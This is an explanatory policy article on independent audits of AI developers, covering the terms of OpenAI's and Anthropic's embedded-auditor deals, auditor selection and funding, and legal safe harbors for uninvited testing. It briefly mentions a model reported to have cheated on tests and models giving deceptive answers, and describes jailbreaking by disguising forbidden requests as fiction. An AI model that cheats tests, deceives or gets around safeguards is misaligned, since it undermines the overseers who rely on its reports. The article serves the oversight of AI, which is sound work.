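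OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. It has also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because the data might make OpenAI look bad.

This rule is hard to enforce because it depends on OpenAI's motives. Most facts about an unreleased model that would embarrass OpenAI are also confidential, so OpenAI could nearly always give a permissible reason for a cut, and Apollo would have to show that embarrassment was the real one. Anthropic's rule for METR is easier to apply because both sides can check whether the disputed sentence falls into one of the agreed categories, without guessing at motives. They might still disagree about whether it does.

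Apollo's rule gives Apollo something to cite in an argument and should at least prevent the crudest requests. Apollo's right to disclose limits is more important. If OpenAI cut the evidence for a damaging finding but left the finding in place, readers would know why the support looked thin.

Transluce has editorial control over its report and a similar right to say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But it agreed not to publish results related to models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though its access includes at least one such model.

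Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests catches 90 of 100 deceptive answers from a released model, but only 40 of 100 from a stronger internal one. It could publish the first number but not the second. Every sentence in the report would be true, but readers would conclude that the test works well, when it misses most deceptive answers from the model that is probably more dangerous. Transluce might be able to say that the restriction had affected its conclusions, but not in which direction.

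OpenAI understandably wants to hide how capable its next model is. It could do so with a narrower rule that lets Transluce report that a test performed worse on an unreleased model, without naming the model or giving its scores.

Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee an unredacted version of its findings, so managers can't keep the result for the internal model from the directors who oversee safety. The published terms don't require the committee to tell the public what it does with the information. A similar bar on publication would harm Apollo's work even more, because one of its four claims is about what models do during internal use.

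### The terms side by side

The table leaves out SecureBio, whose work is much narrower, and Goodfire, whose terms Mother Jones found the vaguest of OpenAI's four.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration and staff | Six people; no end date reported | Six people for four months | Six weeks; team size not reported | Length and team size not reported |
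| Access | Internal systems, roughly on a par with Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Code, data, training records, checkpoints and monitoring systems relevant to four claims | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run |
| Excluded information | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; some material withheld for feasibility, security or intellectual property | Anything that OpenAI declines to add | Other training runs |
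| Contact with employees | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | A list of approved staff, to which Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | None listed |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports with independent conclusions | Editorial control, but no results about internal-only models | Independent, though OpenAI can request delays |
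| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information | Confidential information |
| Right to disclose limits | Can describe redactions and say whether they were justified | Can explain the effect of redactions and report declined attestations | Can report declined requests and the effect of restrictions | Not reported |
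| Disputes | Public criticism of redactions; no arbitrator reported | OpenAI's dispute protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | OpenAI's dispute protocol |

METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest on access and employees. Transluce arguably got a better term than METR on disclosing limits, because its right explicitly covers requests the developer refused as well as text the developer removed. An auditor negotiating a new contract could reasonably ask for both sets of terms.

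### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics compared OpenAI's agreements with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that the auditors had very narrow scopes, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She added that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Access to Slack would matter because staff write chat messages at the time of an event, before anyone knows that an auditor will ask about it, and they mention documents and worries that never reach a formal report. An auditor who can search the messages depends less on what the company thinks to provide. The messages also contain personal remarks, customer matters and legal advice, so OpenAI would have had some reason to filter them. It could have offered a search limited to channels about safety and training.

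The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at the company he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these conversations were happening when Altman had already committed publicly, and nobody had a good answer. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the auditors would investigate and had given each auditor different terms.

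Mowshowitz also noted that none of the four projects mainly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the primary job of an embedded auditor. In its September document, OpenAI had asked for a similar check, on whether staff followed the conditions of a safety case. Transluce will see some safety case documents, but its task is to judge the quality of the tests.

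Some critics were partly supportive. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the projects were a reasonable first step. Mowshowitz agreed and praised OpenAI's choice of partners. Apollo Research describes its own agreement as a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations, which seems accurate.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and help establish best practices. It added that auditors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

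The lack of standards helps explain why the four agreements differ so much, but not why OpenAI offered so much less than Altman had promised. "Employee-like" has a fairly plain meaning, and Anthropic gave METR something close to it a month earlier without any standard to follow. A better defence would be that OpenAI is dealing with four organisations at once, and that each can answer a narrow question properly in a few weeks. Anthropic has given its widest access to only one auditor.

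OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results influence release decisions, but they haven't finalised the details. METR's broader monitoring review also depends on an agreement the two sides have yet to reach. The critics will probably have been right if these plans stall, but if both go ahead on better terms, with deeper access, the November agreements will look like the pilots OpenAI described.

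### Reports since the agreements

No findings from METR's embedded team at Anthropic had appeared by early December. METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5, including the one on how fast the company's research was accelerating, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the new embedded program, Boston 25 News reported. On December 5, METR's home page featured nothing newer than those reports.

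OpenAI's auditors need more time. Transluce's six weeks will run until at least mid-January 2027. Apollo did not say when its four months would begin, but they would not end before mid-March even if its staff had started on the day of the announcement.

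## Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI picked every auditor in those agreements. When Anthropic announced its terms in October 2026, Reuters reported that experts consider this a threat to the auditors' independence. A developer that chooses its own auditor can avoid a harsh one without breaking any promise about access or publication.

Choosing and paying are separate powers, and different people can hold them. The table shows four ways to arrange this.

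| Arrangement | Who can drop the auditor | What could bias the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | The developer | Fear of losing both fees and access |
| The developer chooses and donors pay | The developer, by ending access; donors, by ending grants | Fear of losing access; a wish to confirm what donors already believe |
| A pooled fund pays and a third party assigns | The third party | A wish to please the third party or whoever controls it |
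| A regulator chooses | The regulator | Political pressure on the regulator; hope of a later job in the industry |

### The developer chooses and pays

Private auditors check company accounts, food safety, timber and flowers. In these markets, the audited company usually hires and pays the auditor, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

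An auditor's main worry is whether the developer will hire it again. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $100,000 on each audit and hopes to do four more for the same developer. If a blunt report lowers its chance of getting that work from 90% to 50%, the report costs it an average of $160,000 in future profit, which is more than it made on the audit. The auditor therefore has a financial reason to soften its report even if nobody offers a bribe or makes a threat.

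Credit ratings provide some evidence that the prospect of future business influences raters. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In November 2025 OpenAI said that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as money or as free use of its models, and that some decline. It argued that auditing needs stable funding. This is a fair point, since otherwise only organisations with generous donors could do it. OpenAI also promised never to make payment depend on an audit's results. That rules out the most direct financial pressure, but OpenAI could still respond to an unfavourable audit by hiring a different auditor next time without breaking its promise.

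OpenAI's contract excerpts call the auditor a "Supplier" that performs services for OpenAI. They also cover cases where OpenAI "licenses back" to the auditor the right to use the auditor's own work in research, which suggests that OpenAI sometimes owns what the auditor produces. A paid auditor should check whether the contract gives the developer ownership of the report.

### The developer chooses and donors pay

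METR relies on donors. On August 14, 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to assess risks and investigate AI incidents. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR uses this for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the companies subsidise some of its other work. METR could probably replace much of that subsidy with the $71 million, but it would still need a developer's agreement to get access to an unreleased model.

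Much of METR's work depends on that access. Its website lists 15 reports evaluating particular models. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without any company's involvement. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped inviting METR, it could test only their public products.

The hypothetical auditor above would therefore face much the same choice if donors paid for everything. It would have no profit to lose, but a blunt report would still reduce its chance of seeing the developer's next four models from 90% to 50%. An auditor that cares about safety may mind losing access more than losing a fee, because it could tell itself that softening one sentence now will let it catch something worse next year.

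Repeated audits make the problem harder to avoid. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report* to be repeated periodically, so it will need the companies' cooperation each time. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. But Transluce may well be writing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the larger assessment planned for 2027.

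Auditors have depended on invitations from developers for years. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described talking to AI companies about whether they would like to work with it. In a comment on AI Lab Watch's post about outside evaluators, someone from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio wished the US government would require developers to let organisations like SecureBio test models before release. Without such a requirement, the commenter supposed, it was up to each company to arrange the testing.

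So far, developers have kept inviting METR back after it criticized them. In May 2026 it called a sentence in one of Anthropic's risk reports inaccurate, and by October it had six people working inside the company. In June it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests, and OpenAI chose it again in November. This is encouraging, but METR is the best-known auditor in the field, and dropping it would attract attention. A developer could drop a smaller auditor without anyone noticing. A developer can also keep an auditor but give it less to do, and OpenAI's November agreement with METR was narrower than METR had proposed.

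A contract could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing the auditor its next two audits before it writes the first report. The developer could still end the arrangement early for a serious breach, such as a leak, but would have to state the reason publicly.

Donors may also favor certain findings. A foundation that believes AI is extremely dangerous may prefer to fund an auditor that keeps finding danger, and a donor with shares in an AI company may prefer one that finds little. Several donors with different views would help, as would multi-year grants that don't depend on what the auditor finds. Readers should know who the largest donors are, even when the auditor takes no money from developers.

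### Rules on conflicts of interest

Anthropic requires its auditors to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has more detailed rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports:

- The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.
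- The individual reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation's chain of command, may not have one either.
- These people also may not have family or romantic relationships with anyone at Anthropic, or share a home with them.
- Reviewers should have incentives to be candid. For example, their revenue, reputation and success should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them.

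The rule about candor is the only one that addresses an auditor's hope of being hired again, and it is fairly weak, because an auditor that earned 90% of its revenue from AI developers wouldn't depend on them entirely. Counting "similar companies" is sensible, though, since an auditor with three developer clients may worry that offending one will put off the others. The rule on relationships doesn't cover close friends or former colleagues, who are hard to avoid in a small field.

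Anthropic selects the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them. The February 2026 version of the policy only required Anthropic to consult the trust. That changed on April 29, when the trust also gained the power to request a review (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can now reject a reviewer it considers too friendly, but it can't appoint a tougher one that management never proposed.

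OpenAI checks individuals as well as organisations. Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI approves each member of the research team in many of the November projects.

Some screening of an auditor's staff is necessary, since no company should have to give its source code to someone about to join a rival. But a developer that can approve staff can also exclude the only person on the team who knows where to look for problems. It could reject a researcher who had criticised it publicly and cite confidentiality, and the report would still be published under the auditor's name. Auditors could report how many people the developer rejected and on what grounds, without naming them, just as Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI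 declined.

OpenAI's 2026 rules for embedded auditors also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A disclosure tells the developer, and ideally the public, about an auditor's shares, past jobs and other clients. A *cooling-off period* is a required wait before someone moves from one role to another. It can stop a former employee from auditing a system she helped build, or stop an auditor from taking a job at the developer soon after reviewing it. The prospect of a future job needs guarding against at least as much as loyalty to an old one, because an auditor who hopes to join the developer has a reason to go easy on it.

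Cooling-off periods are a problem where few people have the right skills. Former employees know which records exist and what the internal jargon means, so barring them from auditing the company for two years would exclude some of the most useful auditors. A narrower rule could bar them only from auditing projects they had worked on. Barring auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit would reduce the supply of auditors less, though the auditing organization might have to pay people more to accept the restriction.

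### Goodfire's ties to OpenAI

Goodfire, the interpretability company in OpenAI's November program, is a hard case for such rules because AI developers are natural customers for its platform, which is used to examine and change what happens inside AI models. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026).

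OpenAI may also have wanted to own Goodfire. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026 while it was investigating its safety incidents. Sam Altman reportedly took part in the discussions. People familiar with the matter said a senior OpenAI executive had proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making another commercial arrangement with it. They did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

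If that account is right, Goodfire has strong reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which could become a major customer or make another offer. A damaging public report could also worry other developers considering buying Goodfire's tools. Mowshowitz mentioned the reported talks and invited readers to draw their own conclusions about the company's motives.

Goodfire's commercial interests could also make it more thorough. Its platform is more valuable if it can catch misbehavior that ordinary monitoring misses, so Goodfire has a strong incentive to look hard and to tell OpenAI's researchers what it finds. Its private warnings may therefore be quite reliable. A public statement that a training run looked healthy deserves more caution, because it would please a customer and advertise the product.

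Anthropic has a financial interest in Goodfire too. It joined the company's $50 million funding round in April 2025 (Silicon Valley Daily, *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A*, 2025). IT之家 puts Anthropic's contribution at $1 million, or 2% of the round. A rival's investment could in theory tempt Goodfire to make OpenAI look bad, but $1 million is tiny next to a $5 billion offer.

The investment does expose a gap in Anthropic's rules. They explicitly forbid reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, but don't mention reviewers in which Anthropic has invested. The general ban on conflicts of interest could cover this, but an explicit rule would be better. That rule should also cover recent talks about Anthropic buying the reviewer, since a reviewer can hope for an offer even if neither company owns shares in the other.

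None of this shows that Goodfire will mislead anyone, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The conflict of interest would matter much more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's findings as independent evidence that its models are safe. In each publication, Goodfire could disclose its sales to OpenAI, any acquisition talks in the previous two years, and any AI developers that have invested in it.

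### Letting someone else choose

A pooled fund could collect fees from all large developers, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing power. A separate body would then assign auditors and pay them from the fund. An auditor would gain nothing by pleasing the developer, because the developer could not rehire or drop it. It would want to please the assigning body instead, which is an improvement only if that body is independent of the companies that pay into the fund and rewards accuracy, which requires some way of checking the auditors' work. If contributions were voluntary, a large developer could threaten to leave after a bad report, and the assigning body might start to favor lenient auditors.

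A regulator could choose the auditor or send its own staff. If the law also required the developer to open its records, the auditor would no longer need the developer's permission. But auditors might then hesitate to report that the regulator had missed something, and a government that wants its national AI companies to succeed might not welcome bad news about them. Regulators can also do the job badly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the High Court created a system of private pollution audits in 1996 because people thought government inspections had failed.

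### The Gujarat trial

The private audits also failed, and the attempt to fix them produced the best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor. Under the court's system, industrial plants hired and paid their own auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The system had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

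Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system with four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
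3. **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check some of these plants, without warning the auditors, so they could compare both groups with independent measurements.

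| Result near the end of the second year | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 7% of the particle readings as over the limit, while the repeat checks found 59%. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the particle readings show that some auditors were still making up convenient numbers.

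Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants the researchers assigned them to than at plants that hired them, so better auditors joining the reformed system can't explain the results. The firms responded to their incentives, which is a good reason not to rely only on an auditor's reputation for integrity.

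Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The size of the effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised that group's average. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

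The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator warned plants of closure or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The trial can't show which of the four parts caused the effect, because every plant in the reformed group received all four. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing.

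Duflo and colleagues also had reasons to think that the parts depended on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. With repeat checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient because plants could choose whom to hire. Plants could also still shop for a friendly auditor if central payment were the only change.

METR and Transluce don't get their funding from the developer, but the developer still picks them, so their arrangement resembles central payment without independent selection. The Gujarat trial is therefore weak evidence that refusing a developer's money is enough to make an auditor independent.

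### Applying the results where auditors are scarce

In both years, more auditors in Gujarat volunteered than the reformed system could use, and 42 firms took part in the audit market in the first year. AI has far fewer auditors, and their expertise differs, so a random draw could assign biosecurity specialists to study whether a model deceives its developer.

Suppose four organisations can assess deception. If one sells software to the developer and another already works inside a rival, only two remain, and the developer can easily guess which one will audit it. An assigning body could still choose between those two at random, which is better than letting the developer pick. But it should make a separate draw for each subject and let the developer object only on listed grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

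Assignments would also have to last longer. An auditor can measure a boiler's smoke in a day, but may need months to learn how an AI company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors must first learn a client's business. A fixed term of two or three years would give an AI auditor time to use what it had learned, and the developer couldn't end it early because of a bad report.

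Repeat checks would work for some AI findings, because a second auditor could rerun a test on the same version of a model and compare the scores. But experts have no instrument for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, so two honest auditors could disagree, and a bonus for accuracy would be hard to calculate. A bonus for agreement could encourage auditors to copy each other.

Another kind of check may suit AI better. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An assigning body could ask a developer to train a harmless, hidden flaw into a test model, then see which auditors report it. Because the body would already know about the flaw, it could use the results to measure the auditors' skill and honesty. However, an auditor might behave differently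 when a finding would hurt the developer.

The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI audits. Plants cleaned up because a regulator could shut them down, while an AI developer that receives a bad audit may face only embarrassment. Without penalties, honest reports might not change the developer's behavior much, though they would still be useful to the public.

Scarcity gives a respected auditor some bargaining power, since a developer that wants a credible report has few alternatives. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in a market with few auditors, but say recent US experience suggests that reputation isn't enough without oversight. The assigning body would also have no choice of auditor in a subject with only one qualified candidate. In its first years, a pooled fund might do more good by paying to train a second auditor.

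## Legal and technical safe harbors for uninvited testing

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot dangerous questions and publish the answers, without needing to be selected or paid. A developer therefore can't avoid a harsh critic by hiring a gentler one, but it can close the critic's account or threaten a lawsuit, which safe harbors are meant to prevent.

### Breach of contract and the lost account

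Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many common ways of finding flaws. One is *jailbreaking*, wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. A tester who does this breaks a contract. The developer could sue but would struggle to recover much money, since a few hundred unusual prompts cost it almost nothing.

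Developers can also close a tester's account, which costs less than suing and doesn't need a judge. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. In the case they describe most fully, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the artist's costs soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts harder to open. Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

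It's hard to say how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions with people who test models, and withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the researchers. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone too worried to start testing. They also noticed that most of this research used either Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and test without an account, or models from OpenAI, which often enforced its terms loosely. If testers choose models partly by the risk of a ban, the public learns less about developers that enforce their terms more strictly.

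In an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) reported that researchers without connections at the leading companies feared hurting their chances of a job there, as well as losing their accounts.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Other parts of the act cover damage to computers. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a company can sue, though it usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

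Prosecutors used to argue that people exceeded their authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act whenever they used a computer for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, breaking a website's terms of service might have been a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he had permission to use, though not for that purpose. The Court held 6–3 that he hadn't violated the act, because its ban on exceeding authorized access covers only people who enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders.

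This makes an ordinary jailbreak much safer legally. A customer who disguises a request for virus instructions as a scene in a novel has permission to use the chatbot and breaks only a rule about what she may ask. A developer could argue that its safeguards are a gate and that she forced it open. But the safeguards control what the model writes, and getting past them doesn't let her into another part of the computer. She seems to have the better argument, though *Van Buren* did not involve AI and a court might disagree.

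Her legal position would be weaker if her prompts extracted another customer's conversation or the developer's source code, because those are much closer to files in a locked folder. The Court also left open whether a contract can put information off limits, or only a technical barrier can. *Van Buren* doesn't protect a tester whose experiment crashes the service, since the rules on damage don't depend on what counts as exceeding authorized access.

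Testing after a ban is riskier still. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability under the CFAA. But it held that Power Ventures did violate the act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A tester who opens a second account after a developer has banned her personally is in a similar position.

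Companies sometimes call testing "hacking". When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued in its defense that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. OpenAI did not bring a hacking claim, but the accusation might still alarm a researcher without the newspaper's legal resources.

### What the Justice Department's policy protects

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way that avoids harm to the public, and the researcher must use the results mainly to promote security or safety. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet doesn't qualify. The department also said it would not prosecute people merely for breaking the terms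 of service of a website open to the public.

The policy clearly covers a tester who finds that a chatbot reveals strangers' credit card numbers. It may not cover one who finds that the chatbot gives worse medical advice to women, because biased advice may not be a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and was still waiting in early 2026.

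Even where the policy applies, it restrains only federal prosecutors. A developer can still sue, a state can still enforce its own computer crime law, and a later administration can withdraw the policy.

### Section 1201 and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally prohibits bypassing technical locks that restrict access to copyrighted works, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Congress was mainly concerned with people copying films and music, but copyright also covers software. A company can therefore invoke the section against someone who breaks a digital lock to study a program, even if that person copies nothing. Wilful violations for profit can be crimes.

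Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant temporary exemptions. Security researchers already have one. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The proposal grew to cover research on AI "trustworthiness" in general, including sexually explicit outputs and outputs that infringe copyright. HackerOne, academic researchers and an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council supported it, and the Justice Department wrote to the Copyright Office calling for legal protection for AI research.

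The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Shira Perlmutter, who then led the Copyright Office, accepted that the research was important. But she concluded that the researchers' problems "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. Her reasoning seems reasonable, because an exemption from copyright law can't make a company reopen a researcher's account.

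Her reasoning also helped testers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that, in the Copyright Office's view, three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits. A tester who receives a legal threat over one of these can now cite the office's view. But that view doesn't bind courts or affect the CFAA, so opening a new account after a ban could still be risky under the CFAA.

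| What the tester does | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Section 1201 | The account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguises a forbidden request as fiction | Probably no violation after *Van Buren* | No violation, in the Copyright Office's view | The developer can close it |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Risky if the developer has clearly withdrawn permission | No violation, in the office's view | The developer can close the new one too |
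| Gets round a limit on the rate of requests | Unsettled, and riskier if the service fails | No violation, in the office's view | The developer can close it |
| Breaks the encryption on a model stored in a device she owns | Little risk | Probably a violation, unless she is looking for security flaws | There may be no account to lose |

The U.S. Copyright Office is considering a new round of exemptions. On October 28, 2026, it announced that it had sorted the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, supporters must submit their first evidence by December 7, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the protection for security research should continue until 2030.

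AI researchers who ask again for an exemption will need to identify a method of testing that section 1201 prevents. The last row of the table describes the most likely candidate. Another petition may not be worth the effort, however. *Unbalanced Interests* (Weinberg, 2026) describes dozens of organisations spending thousands of hours on thousands of pages in the 2023–24 round, and a successful petition wins only three years of protection. A developer could give testers more protection by publishing a few paragraphs on its website.

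### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed terms for legal and technical safe harbors for uninvited testing. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. The proposal covers any flaw in a released system, including any output that the developer's rules prohibit.

Under a legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to threaten or sue a good-faith tester who follows its rules for reporting flaws. It treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up any claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives the terms of service that would otherwise forbid the test. If somebody else sues the tester, the developer makes it known that the research was in good faith. Most importantly, the developer can't be the only judge of good faith.

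In return, the tester must:

- test only the systems that the developer has listed
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid harming users or disrupting the service
- stop if a flaw exposes other people's data, report it at once and delete any copies

The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts from suspension. The main difficulty is that a researcher asking for bomb-making instructions looks exactly like a criminal asking for them. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell them apart. A trusted outside body, such as a university, could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable keys to the developer's systems. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Or the developer could keep control of access but offer a fair appeal to researchers it suspends.

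Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm more readily in Zulu than in English. The appeal route would go roughly like this:

1. Before she starts, she registers her name, university, account key, topic and dates, and lists the rules she expects to break.
2. After a few hundred prompts, the developer's automated filter flags her account.
3. Staff find her registration. They check whether a recognised research institution stands behind the account, whether the prompts match her plan, and whether she has broken the rules on reporting flaws.
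4. If they still have doubts, they can suspend the account, but they explain why to her university or supervisor.
5. She appeals, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets a decision by a fixed deadline, such as 30 days.

This seems workable for a student at a large university, but an artist with no institution would fail one of the checks in the third step, even though an artist's suspensions were the paper's main example. Advance approval has a similar weakness if the developer picks only a few friendly partners, as the proposal acknowledges.

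Registration also tells the developer which accounts belong to testers. A developer could in theory make its model behave better for those accounts, and readers would then learn little about how it behaves for ordinary customers. The university could avoid this by holding the register itself and revealing an entry only after the developer flags the account.

### Company policies in 2024 and since

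Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024. None offered complete protection.

| Company | Legal protection for testing models | Appeal after a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, plus some research on model safety | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, with the company as sole judge of good faith | None found |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only, with the company as sole judge | None found |
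| Cohere | Permission for "intentional stress testing", but no explicit legal promise | None found |
| Google | None for safety research | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

In January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its policy to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", which shows that a developer could make such a change within weeks. Longpre and colleagues thought the new wording left some doubt about what it covered. For example, a journalist or a small nonprofit might not count as "academic".

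In July 2023 several AI companies pledged at the White House to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". But in June 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre accused AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed safety flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by members of the same group, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and that companies' rules didn't let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to look for threats to national security.

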